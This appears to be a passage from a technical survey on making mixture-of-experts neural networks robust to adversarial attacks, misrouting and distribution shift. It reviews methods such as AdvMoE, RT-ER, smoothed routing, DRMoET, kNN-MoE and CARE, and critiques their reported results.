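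*Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that adversarial training worked much less well on MoEs than on dense networks. The researchers built their MoEs from convolutional networks, whose layers each compute feature maps called channels. By default, each layer had two experts, each using half the channels, and ran one expert. The MoE therefore had about as many parameters as the original dense network but needed 57% to 72% less computation per image. V-MoE, by contrast, had far more parameters than the dense models it was compared with.

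Without defence, such an MoE scored 0% under a 50-step PGD attack. Adversarial training with TRADES raised this to 45.6% on CIFAR-10, but a small dense network with the same number of parameters as a single route reached 48.1%. The MoE scored 1.2 to 5.6 percentage points below the small dense network in all 12 combinations of dataset and architecture, and its clean accuracy was also lower.

To find out why, the researchers first trained only the routers on adversarial examples, leaving the rest of the network as it was after ordinary training. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 37.6%. They then trained the rest of the network, which improved accuracy further but made the routes easier to change, probably because the routers had adapted to features that this second stage altered.

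Their remedy, AdvMoE, alternates between the two parts. With $\phi$ for the routers' weights and $\psi$ for all the others, the aim is

$$\min_{\psi}\ L(\psi,\,\phi^*(\psi)), \qquad \phi^*(\psi) = \arg\min_{\phi}\ L(\psi,\,\phi),$$

where $L$ is the TRADES loss. The network should do well under attack when paired with the routers that suit it best. Finding the best routers after every change would take too long, so AdvMoE makes one update to the routers with the rest of the network fixed, generates a new attack on another batch, and makes one update to the rest with the routers fixed. This roughly doubles the cost of training.

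The table gives accuracy in percent under 50-step PGD. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 2/255 on the others.

| Dataset | Network | Dense, full | Dense, small | MoE, ordinary adversarial training | MoE, AdvMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 50.1 | 48.1 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 51.8 | 50.7 | 46.7 | 55.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 22.7 | 28.1 |
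| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 27.9 | 26.3 | 22.9 | 28.8 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 38.2 | 36.3 | 34.4 | 40.0 |
| TinyImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 38.8 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 40.2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 44.6 | 41.2 | 35.6 | 43.3 |
| ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 46.8 |

AdvMoE beat ordinary adversarial training of the same MoE in all 12 combinations, and it beat the full dense network in nine. The researchers also ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR models in the table. Under that attack, AdvMoE's lead over the dense network shrank from between 0.8 and 4.0 points to between 0.1 and 0.8, but its lead over ordinary adversarial training of the MoE held up, at 4.7 to 7.0 points. So the alternating method probably does repair the MoE, and the resulting network is about as robust as a dense one of equal total size, with roughly a third of the computation.

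AdvMoE worked best with a few large experts. With eight or more experts, each with less than half of a layer's channels, it fell well behind the dense network. The researchers suggest that more possible routes make the routers harder to train and that small experts have too little capacity. This is discouraging for language models, which often have dozens of small experts per layer.

The weakness of ordinary adversarial training may also be specific to convolutional MoEs. On a small vision transformer with experts, AdvMoE scored 45.9% under attack and ordinary adversarial training scored 44.6%, a much smaller gap than on convolutional MoEs. Puigcerver and colleagues used the ordinary method on V-MoE, which still outperformed its dense counterpart.

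### Training the expert that might run next

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training was unstable on their CIFAR-10 model, whose experts are complete networks. Between the 80th and 90th passes through the data, clean accuracy dropped by more than 20% and accuracy under attack by more than 10%. They attribute the drops to altered images reaching experts that the training had neglected.

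Their defence concentrates on the experts, which they judged to be weaker than the router. The attack with fixed routing weights reduced accuracy to 3.1% for their undefended CIFAR-10 model and 29.2% for a TinyImageNet model with vision-transformer experts. They also searched for image changes that would mislead the router while the experts processed the clean image. When the whole model processed the altered images, accuracy was 54.7% on CIFAR-10 and 59.0% on TinyImageNet.

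Their method, RT-ER, adds a term for the expert with the second-highest router weight on the altered picture, $f_2$, since a small change in routing would bring it into use:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|z\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+z),\,y) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_2(x+z)\,\|\,f_2(x)\big).$$

If this expert gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1 on a clean picture, but 0.6 and 0.4 on the altered copy, the divergence is 0.31. With $\beta = 6$, the value used in the main experiments, this adds 1.9 to the loss, even if the expert that ran classified the picture correctly. Raising $\beta$ to 9 reduced the model's accuracy to chance, because the penalty favored preserving the meaningless outputs the experts had at the start of training. The paper's appendix gives a version of the loss that covers all the experts, which would take more computation than running the one extra expert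 described in the main text.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent. All the models are MoEs with four ResNet-18 experts.

| Training | Clean | PGD on whole model | PGD on experts | PGD on router | AutoAttack on whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1 | 52.5 | 3.1 | 54.7 | 14.3 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 79.1 | 53.7 | 73.9 | 78.9 | – |
| TRADES | 83.8 | 52.5 | 72.7 | 76.6 | 38.9 |
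| AdvMoE | 76.8 | 58.7 | 73.8 | 74.0 | 44.2 |
| RT-ER | 77.8 | 69.1 | 75.7 | 72.3 | 54.4 |

RT-ER was the most robust under both attacks on the whole model, by about ten points. AdvMoE also beat TRADES, which supports alternating training with a result from another research group, though AdvMoE lost seven points of clean accuracy. RT-ER's gain was smaller on TinyImageNet, where its lowest accuracy under the three PGD attacks was 46.3%, compared with 42.1% for ordinary adversarial training.

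The PGD figures probably still overstate robustness. RT-ER lost 14.7 points when the attack changed from PGD to AutoAttack, and the two other methods lost about as much. The dense networks in the earlier AdvMoE tests lost only four to seven points. Some of the difference may come from the training set-up, but it is also consistent with routing preventing PGD from finding adversarial examples, as it did in the undefended model.

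### Pairing a standard MoE with a robust one

Adversarial training cost the CIFAR-10 model more than 13 points of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover them by blending the outputs of a standard MoE, $F_S$, and a robust one, $F_R$:

$$F_D(x) = (1-\alpha)\,F_S(x) + \alpha\,F_R(x), \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

They prove that the blend keeps its correct answer $y$ under any change no larger than

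$$\epsilon = \min_{k\neq y}\ \frac{\alpha\, m_k - (1-\alpha)}{\alpha\, K_k},$$

where $m_k$ is the robust MoE's probability for the correct class minus its probability for class $k$, and $K_k$ combines the Lipschitz constants of its router and experts. The proof assumes the worst about the standard MoE, that an attacker can make it put all its probability on a wrong class. With $\alpha = 0.7$, it then adds 0.3 to that class, so the robust MoE must favour the correct class by more than $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$ for any guarantee. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the required lead is 1, which leaves no room for any change at all.

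The proof also assumes that the routing weights change smoothly. The tested models run only the top-ranked expert, so their routing can change abruptly, and the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

The researchers first combined two separately trained MoEs. They then trained a pair together, alternating between RT-ER updates to the robust MoE and updates to both MoEs on clean images. Attacks could target the combined model or either MoE, so the table gives the lowest accuracy, in percent, among the reported targets. For RT-ER alone, the targets are the whole model, the experts and the router.

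| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | Lowest under PGD | Lowest under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-ER alone | 77.8 | 69.1 | 54.4 |
| Pair trained separately, $\alpha = 0.7$ | 89.8 | 52.9 | 14.3 |
| Pair trained together, $\alpha = 0.7$ | 92.3 | 68.7 | 45.6 |

Training the pair together recovered all the lost clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues say it also improved robustness, because accuracy under PGD on the whole blend rose to 74.6%. But an AutoAttack on the standard half lowered accuracy to 45.6%, about nine points below RT-ER alone. Joint training therefore made the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness much better but did not remove it. The pair also has to run two MoEs on every image.

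### Robust experts that the router doesn't favour

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training could work well on a convolutional MoE. Their networks were mostly dense, with expert layers only near the end. ResNet-18 did best on CIFAR-100 when a single MoE layer replaced the last residual block (a pair of convolutional layers with a connection that skips them). After adversarial training, this version was more accurate than the dense network on clean and attacked images. Adding another MoE layer did not reliably help. Using more than eight experts did not reliably help either, perhaps because each expert then received too few images.

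Whether routing collapsed depended on the load-balancing penalty. With the "switch" loss, which is common in language models, the router sent most images to a few experts, and in some cases to one. A penalty based on entropy, which measures how evenly the router spreads its weight over the experts, kept more experts in use and usually gave better accuracy under attack. A collapsed MoE is close to a dense network with unused parameters, so specialisation can't explain much of its robustness.

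The researchers also switched off the router and sent every picture to one fixed expert. In three of five models trained with the switch loss, some fixed experts were more accurate under attack than the full MoE, and they beat the dense network by up to 7.5 percentage points. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that these experts became robust because they received most of the adversarial training. Fixing the expert also prevents the attacker from changing the route, which may explain part of the gain. The best experts were identified from their test results, so some of the margin may be luck.

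A router could in principle learn to prefer such experts. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) describes a method for models that classify the nodes of a graph. The method first trains the experts to rely on different features, then treats strong disagreement among them as a sign that someone has tampered with a node. It also trains the router to give more weight to experts that disagree with the original prediction. This depends on the dissenting experts being the robust ones, which may not be true when an attacker targets them directly.

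### A penalty for inconsistent routes

Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Routers Against Input Perturbations for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Vision Transformers*, trained the router to be steady without using attacks. They make two randomly altered copies of each training picture, for example by cropping or flipping it, and match up the patches that show the same part of the scene. If $r$ and $r'$ are the router's weights for a matched pair of patches and $E$ is the number of experts, they compute a table

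$$S_{ij} = E \times \text{average of } r_i\, r'_j,$$

and add the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{E}\sum_i (1 - S_{ii})^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{E(E-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} S_{ij}^2.$$

With two experts and two pairs of patches, the penalty is zero when both copies of one patch go entirely to expert 1 and both copies of the other go entirely to expert 2, because $S$ then has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If one copy of a patch switches experts, an off-diagonal entry rises to 1 and a diagonal entry falls to 0. If every patch goes to expert 1, the diagonal entries become 2 and 0, which also raises the penalty. The formula therefore discourages both unstable routes and collapse onto one expert, and it replaces V-MoE's load-balancing losses.

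In a small V-MoE with eight experts per MoE layer, the share of matched patches that kept the same two experts rose from 45% to 59%. ImageNet accuracy rose only from 75.8% to 76.3%, which fits the earlier evidence that many route changes do little harm. The two models also differed in augmentation, since only the baseline trained on blended images.

Kada and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, and stability under random crops does not guarantee stability under attack. The penalty also made the router more confident, raising its average top weight from 0.76 to 0.88. This moves typical patches away from the routing boundary, but it can also weaken the gradients that gradient-based attacks rely on. A test would therefore need attacks adapted to the routing.

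### Which part is weaker?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experts are weaker than the router, but their results support this only for the undefended models and some of the adversarially trained ones. After RT-ER training on CIFAR-10, attacking the router did slightly more damage than attacking the experts, under both PGD and AutoAttack. On TinyImageNet the experts still looked weaker, but accuracy under the router attack was 81.3%, above the clean accuracy of 68.5%. An attack shouldn't raise accuracy by 13 points, so those router figures may come from a different set of images.

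In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that a router can look robust mainly because the attack on it is weak. They tested an adversarially trained video classifier that runs one expert per clip. Ordinary PGD aimed at the router left accuracy above 42%. They then designed an attack that searches for the direction in which the router's output changes fastest, adjusts the step size for each frame, and steers the clip towards the expert the router ranked lowest. They report that this attack outperformed PGD by nearly 24%, apparently in percentage points. They also report that attacking the router and the whole model together did more damage, and that training against this joint attack improved robustness.

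The design of the experts also matters. Zhang and colleagues use a router with a single simple layer, and their experts are complete classifiers, so an image sent to the wrong expert still has a good chance of being labeled correctly. In the convolutional MoEs used to test AdvMoE, every layer routes its input separately and passes its output to the next, so routing errors have more chances to build up.

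The studies also used different measures of robustness. In the AdvMoE experiments, an attack on the routers counted as successful if any layer changed its selection of experts. Zhang and colleagues instead recorded whether the final label was correct. A router that often swaps between similar experts would do badly on the AdvMoE measure but well on theirs.

Puigcerver and colleagues' Lemma 1 bounds an MoE's sensitivity to small input changes by adding a term for the experts and a term for the router. For two blended experts with equal weights, the router's term is

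$$\tfrac14\,\big|f_1(x)-f_2(x)\big|\;\|s_1-s_2\|,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the router's weight vectors for the two experts. Doubling the disagreement between the experts doubles the term, and so does doubling the difference between the router's weight vectors. A sensitive router is harmless if the experts agree, so a single ranking of router and experts, measured apart from each other, has limited meaning. RT-ER may work partly by making the likely replacement expert agree with the one it replaces.

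Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, and much of it from CIFAR's tiny images. The AdvMoE tests on ImageNet are the main exception. The closest counterpart for language models is RASA, which Liang and colleagues use to repair refusals by alternating between experts and routers over several rounds. But their attacks reword requests with no fixed limit on the change, and they measure whether responses are harmless, so their results can't show whether adversarial training would leave a language-model MoE more or less robust than a dense model trained the same way. Testing that would require running the same attack, such as a fixed number of word substitutions, on matched MoE and dense models before and after training.

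## Changing the router and preparing experts for wrong routes

Adversarial training exposes a model to hostile inputs but leaves top-k routing unchanged. Some researchers have instead changed the rule for selecting experts, or trained the experts to do less damage when the router selects badly. Most of these methods also improve results on ordinary inputs, which may be reason enough to use them. But a method reduces brittleness only if performance also drops less on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. A defence should also hold up against an attacker who knows how it works, and k-winners-take-all networks failed against such attackers.

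### Blending in the experts just below the cutoff

Tran Huu and colleagues remove the jump in a top-k layer's output when two experts swap places. They do this by also running any expert whose score is less than a margin $\delta$ below the cutoff, at reduced weight. If $r_{(k)}$ is the lowest selected score, they compute

$$u_i = \frac{r_i - r_{(k)} + \delta}{\delta}, \qquad \text{factor}_i = \frac{u_i^a}{u_i^a + (1-u_i)^b}$$

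for each unselected expert within the margin, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. They multiply that expert's exponentiated score by the factor, then rescale all the weights to add up to one.

The earlier example layer had $k = 2$ and scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $a = b = 1$, expert 3 is 0.2 below the cutoff, so its factor is 0.6, and expert 4 is too far below the cutoff to run. The first three experts get weights of 0.65, 0.24 and 0.12, compared with 0.73, 0.27 and zero under ordinary routing. If expert 3's score rises to 1.0, its factor reaches 1 and it has the same weight as expert 2, so the weights don't jump when the two swap places.

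The model learns the margin during training. A penalty widens it when fewer experts run than a target number and narrows it when more do. Tran Huu and colleagues set the target at half an expert above $k$. The target can be this low because, by their geometric analysis, far more inputs lie near a tie between two experts than near a tie among several.

They trained a language model with 16 experts per MoE layer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested it on clean text and on an attacked version. The attack was published in 2023, so it wasn't designed to defeat smoothing. The table gives test perplexities.

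| Model | Target number of experts | Clean | Attacked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-2 routing | 2 | 35.52 | 44.18 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed | 2.5 | 34.35 | 42.85 | 24.7% |
| Smoothed early in training, ordinary top-2 afterwards | 2 | 34.62 | 43.18 | 24.7% |

Smoothing improved both scores, but the attack raised perplexity by about the same proportion as before. The model therefore improved in general quality, with no sign of extra robustness. The smoothed model also runs about 25% more experts, and Tran Huu and colleagues didn't compare it with an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation.

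For the model in the last row, they phased out the smoothing during training and used plain top-2 routing for the final quarter. The jumps had returned by test time, but the model kept about three quarters of the gain on both texts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better training, perhaps because tokens near a routing boundary help train the experts on both sides of it.

On DomainBed, smoothing raised GMoE's average accuracy over five datasets from 66.84% to 67.4%. About two thirds of the gain came from the wildlife photographs of TerraIncognita, where accuracy rose from 45.4% to 47.5%. But Tran Huu and colleagues took most of their GMoE baseline figures from another paper. GMoE's originally published results average 67.9% on the same five datasets, higher than the smoothed model's score. Differences in set-up could therefore explain the gain.

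An attacker could still exploit a smoothed boundary. Smoothing makes the switch between experts gradual, but if the transition is narrow, a modest change to the input can cross it and reach the same experts as before. Tran Huu and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial changes may not behave like the random ones in their theory. Smoothing also supplies a gradient across the boundary, so a smoothed model might do worse under PGD than an ordinary MoE simply because PGD can search it properly.

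Smoothing is more promising for handling the rounding differences that change routes in serving systems. These differences are usually tiny, so even a short ramp should absorb them. In a test on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the researchers moved an input across a routing boundary by smaller and smaller amounts. The change in the smoothed model's output shrank to zero, while the ordinary model's did not. A model that returns to plain top-2 routing after training would lose this protection.

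### Training harder on experts with high loss

Teng and colleagues leave the routing rule alone and try to strengthen the experts that perform badly. In their method, DRMoET, each expert gets a share of the loss on every token it processes. The share is the loss multiplied by the expert's routing weight and by the length of its output vector. The method averages these shares over the batch to get $\ell_i$ for expert $i$, and keeps a slowly changing running average of that figure, $\hat\ell_i$. It then updates the expert's training weight, $\mu_i$:

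$$\mu_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\exp(\mu_i + \eta\,\hat\ell_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\mu_j + \eta\,\hat\ell_j)}.$$

Training minimises the sum of $\mu_i \ell_i$ over all experts and layers, so tokens that pass through experts with high loss get more weight. The constant $\eta$ controls the size of this effect.

The tilt towards weak experts may be very small. Suppose a layer has 32 experts, two of them have running averages of 2.7 and 2.1, and $\eta$ is 0.01. The weaker expert gets about 0.6% more training weight than the stronger one. This difference doesn't build up over many updates, because the exponential acts on $\mu_i$ itself, which always lies between 0 and 1. A more common version of the rule uses the logarithm of $\mu_i$, which would let the difference grow. The tilt would also be larger if the experts' output vectors were long.

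Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving more weight to tokens that produce large expert outputs, regardless of which experts produce them. One of Teng and colleagues' comparisons fits this explanation. With $\eta$ at 0.001, the gain on five benchmarks fell from 1.7 percentage points to 0.4 when they left output length out of the calculation.

In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, 1.7 billion of them active, DRMoET raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 0.6625 to 0.6767. The benchmarks cover school science, common sense and reading comprehension, so the gain is in general quality. Teng and colleagues also tested robustness to bad routing directly by replacing each token's selected experts with experts from the middle of the router's ranking and measuring the loss.

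| Training | Loss with normal routing | Loss with middle-ranked experts | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.187 | 7.249 | 4.062 |
| DRMoET | 3.182 | 7.071 | 3.889 |

DRMoET's excess loss was 4.3% lower, but both models had become useless. Perplexity rose from about 24 to roughly 1,410 with standard training and 1,180 with DRMoET. These figures are better evidence that bad routes are dangerous than that DRMoET helps. Running other high-scoring experts in a single layer did little harm on average in Qwen3, but the replacements in this test ranked far below the experts the router had chosen. Teng and colleagues call such routes plausible but non-optimal, which seems to understate how poor they are. If the smaller model's two shared experts also ran in this test, they did little to limit the damage.

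On 60,000 examples from benchmark families outside the training data, DRMoET narrowed the range of losses across experts by 7%, but the mean loss rose slightly, from 3.151 to 3.157. The study didn't include a dense model, so it can't show whether DRMoET brings an MoE closer to a dense network's tolerance of unfamiliar text.

Running DRMoET takes almost no extra computation, since it reuses outputs that the model computes anyway. Knowing about it wouldn't give an attacker a new method of attack. However, DRMoET wouldn't hinder an attacker much, because anyone who could force tokens onto middle-ranked experts would still cause 96% of the original excess loss.

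### Remembering routes that worked

The tests on frozen models showed that trained routers often miss better routes on difficult tokens. In *Routing by Analogy*, Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) try to find such routes in advance and reuse them. Their method, kNN-MoE, runs the frozen model on a set of reference questions with known answers. At each token, it adjusts the router scores in all layers by one gradient step to make the correct next token more likely. For each layer, it stores the router's input, $x'$, with the adjusted scores, $r_{\text{mem}}$.

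When the model later processes a new token with router input $x$, each layer looks up the most similar stored input and blends the two sets of scores:

$$r_{\text{final}} = (1-\lambda)\,r(x) + \lambda\,r_{\text{mem}}, \qquad \lambda = \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\|x-x'\|^2\right).$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose the router scores expert A at 1.0 and expert B at 0.8, while the stored scores are 0.6 and 1.2. If the stored case is close, with $\lambda = 0.75$, the blended scores are 0.7 and 1.1, and B ranks higher. If it is distant, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the blended scores are 0.96 and 0.84, and A ranks higher, as it did in the router's original scores.

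Lyu and colleagues tested three MoEs on six sets of questions in general knowledge, graduate-level science, medicine and programming. The table gives the percentage of all questions answered correctly. The fine-tuned models were trained on the same reference questions.

| Model | Original | kNN-MoE | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, router only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 26.82 | 27.53 | 27.26 | 25.41 |
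| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.27 | 43.88 | 43.85 | 40.09 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.93 | 53.66 | 56.44 | 52.27 |

The gains of 0.6 to 0.7 points are statistically significant but small. Fine-tuning only the router made all three models worse, while looking up individual routes helped. Using only the nearest neighbour worked best. When Lyu and colleagues averaged over three or more neighbours on a medical exam, accuracy usually fell. They take this as a sign that helpful routes are rare and specific.

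They also sorted OLMoE's test questions by the original model's perplexity. On the third with the highest perplexity, accuracy rose by 6.3 points on a medical licensing exam and 2.1 on MMLU. On the third with the lowest, it fell by 1.1 and 0.1. A gain of 6.2 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, amounts to only about four questions. (The breakdown for another medical exam, MedMCQA, averages 2.6 points, which doesn't match that exam's overall gain of 1.4.)

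Lyu and colleagues interpret high perplexity as distance from the data the router trained on, so they see these results as evidence that the method helps under distribution shift. But a question can also have high perplexity because it is hard. More importantly, the reference questions came from the same kinds of exam as the test questions, so the method had labelled examples of the "unfamiliar" material. The results therefore show adaptation to a known new domain. On text unlike anything in its memory, kNN-MoE falls back on the original router and is about as brittle as before, which is why Lyu and colleagues list severe shift as a limitation.

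Building the memory from 1,000 questions took 0.46 hours for OLMoE, compared with 1.34 hours for fine-tuning. A simple version of the lookup slowed answers by 14% and raised memory use from 16 to 29 gigabytes. With a compressed memory, answers were about 4% slower, memory use rose by about 9%, and accuracy was nearly the same.

The lookup might also create new ways to attack the model. An attacker with access to the memory could search for wording that brings a token close to a stored case with an unsuitable route. Wording that moves the token away from every stored case would switch the method off. Someone able to add questions to the reference set might plant bad routes in it.

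### Running more experts when the router is unsure

*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARE, a method that runs more experts when the router has no clear preference among them. CARE adds experts from highest router weight to lowest until their combined weight reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, one expert would be enough if its weight were 0.85, but five would be needed if the highest weights were 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. If the selected experts' outputs disagree strongly, CARE runs up to two more. The researchers set the threshold on a sample of data so that four of 16 experts run on average, with a minimum of one and a maximum of eight.

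They compared CARE with always using four experts. On their ordinary tests, accuracy was 53.7% with CARE and 52.8% with four experts. On harder or more ambiguous questions from the same subjects, it was 53.1% and 50.3%. Accuracy therefore fell by 0.6 points with CARE and 2.5 points with four experts. If the two sets of tests are otherwise comparable, that would be a reduction in brittleness, unlike the uniform improvement from smoothing.

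This result may not carry over to a large MoE. CARE's experts are small additions (LoRA adapters) to dense language models whose original weights stay frozen. A badly chosen expert changes only the addition, and the dense network still processes every token in full. Saliencro and colleagues also describe the harder questions as "harder-and-flatter", apparently because the router's weights are more evenly spread on them. These questions suit CARE because it responds to that spread.

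Equal computation is also hard to maintain when the data shifts. With a fixed threshold, flatter weights cause more experts to run, so the average number of experts should rise above four. Lowering the threshold would bring the average back down, but an operator would need to know that the data had changed.

The paper's baseline figures are another reason for caution. In all 24 comparisons, which cover 16 benchmarks and two language models, the standard fine-tuning methods DoRA and AdaLoRA score exactly 0.6 and 0.3 points higher, respectively, than LoRA, a third standard method. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to differ by the same amount every time, so CARE's results should carry little weight until another group reproduces them.

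CARE would also be vulnerable to an attacker who could make the router give high weight to the wrong experts. It would then run very few experts, and the ones it left out might have corrected the error. An attacker who wanted to waste the operator's money could instead flatten the router's weights so that twice the usual number of experts run.

### Treating an unsure router as a warning

Uncertainty in the router could also serve to detect unfamiliar inputs. A simple measure is the entropy of the router's weights $p_i$ over $n$ experts:

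$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i.$$

With four experts, equal weights give an entropy of 1, and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12. Researchers usually score a detector by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Saliencro and colleagues report 0.651 for router entropy alone and 0.668 for entropy combined with disagreement among experts. Even if those figures hold up, both detectors would miss many unfamiliar inputs or wrongly flag many familiar ones.

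Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, train the router to express uncertainty about its own scores. In one version, a small added network turns the router's fixed scores, $r$, into a range of possible scores:

$$\tilde r = r + \Delta(x) + L(x)\,z.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is a learned correction, $z$ is random noise and $L(x)$ controls how much each score varies and which scores vary together. Scores can vary together because experts with similar roles tend to suit the same tokens. The method draws several sets of scores, averages the weights they produce and then picks the top $k$ experts. If two experts score 2 and 0, ordinary routing gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the gap between their scores is equally likely to be 4 or 0, the average weights are 0.74 and 0.26, which are closer together because of the uncertainty. A penalty during training keeps the scores close to those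 of the original router.

The other version learns a temperature for each token and divides the scores by it. It then selects experts at random according to the resulting weights. At a temperature of 4, the same two experts would have weights of 0.62 and 0.38. As the temperature approaches zero, the choice becomes ordinary top-k routing. This version takes less compute because it needs no repeated draws.

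Li and Wicker report that AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs rose 12% across Granite, Qwen and DeepSeek MoEs, with less than 1% extra computation. An increase of that size would raise a score from 0.60 to 0.67, or from 0.80 to 0.90, so its practical value depends heavily on the starting point. They also report up to 94% lower calibration error on familiar data, so the model's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely.

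Detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't make the model's answers to them more accurate. It reduces harm only if the operator acts on the warning, for instance by having the model decline to answer or passing the question to another model. Li and Wicker's finding that routes became 38% more stable under noise is closer to evidence of robustness, but the attacks on V-MoE showed that stable routes don't reliably mean accurate answers.

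An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an input that raises the loss while keeping the reported uncertainty low. Selecting experts at random would make single gradients noisier, but an attacker can average gradients over several draws. A fair test would measure how often such an attack both fools the model and escapes detection.

### How alike should experts be?

Misrouting would do no harm at all if every expert computed the same function, but the model would then know no more than a single expert does. How far a developer should go in that direction depends on how often routing fails. If $q$ is the share of misrouted tokens, $a$ is the loss on correctly routed tokens and $b$ is the loss on misrouted ones, the average loss is

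$$(1-q)\,a + q\,b.$$

Suppose a training method makes experts more alike, which lowers $b$ by 1.0 and raises $a$. If 1% of tokens are misrouted, the method is worthwhile only if $a$ rises by less than about 0.01. If an attacker can misroute half of the tokens, it is worthwhile as long as $a$ rises by less than 1.0. A developer who judges a model on ordinary text will therefore favour more specialised experts than one who expects attacks.

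DRMoET's loss was 0.005 lower with normal routing and 0.178 lower with middle-ranked experts. By the same formula, if fewer than about 3% of tokens are misrouted to middle-ranked experts, most of the benefit comes from the small improvement in normal routing.

Another reason for experts that run together to differ is that their differences can make the blended prediction more accurate. When the blend is a weighted average, its squared error equals the experts' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the blend. If the correct value is 10 and two equally weighted experts predict 8 and 12, each has a squared error of 4, but the blend is exactly right. If a change in routing leaves only one of them running, the squared error rises to 4. The differences that improve the blend also make losing an expert more harmful.

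In *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, Veselý and Jitaru (2026) found this pattern in small networks that average the weights from several routers. Adding routers lowered the loss by up to about 10% on three of four tasks. The experts' predictions became more diverse but individually less accurate. These networks run every expert on every input, so a routing error can't leave one out. In a top-k model, experts that depended on each other this way would probably perform poorly when inputs were misrouted.

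However, experts can become more specialised while also becoming a little more competent at other subjects. Under DRMoET, the statistical link between a text's subject and the experts selected for it became 13% stronger, and experts' advantage on their preferred subjects grew by 30%, yet excess loss under forced misrouting fell slightly. The losses above 7 show that these experts were still far from interchangeable.

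Two experts may need to give similar outputs only on tokens near the boundary between them, which could be routed to either. They could still specialise freely on other tokens. RT-ER encourages this agreement with its penalty on the second-ranked expert, and smoothing may do so by training both experts on tokens near the boundary. Researchers could check this by measuring how much neighbouring experts' outputs differ at the boundary before and after such training.

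This local agreement would not help when a large shift in the data sends tokens to experts far from the right ones. The model then needs experts with broader training, or shared experts that can produce a reasonable output when the selected experts fail.
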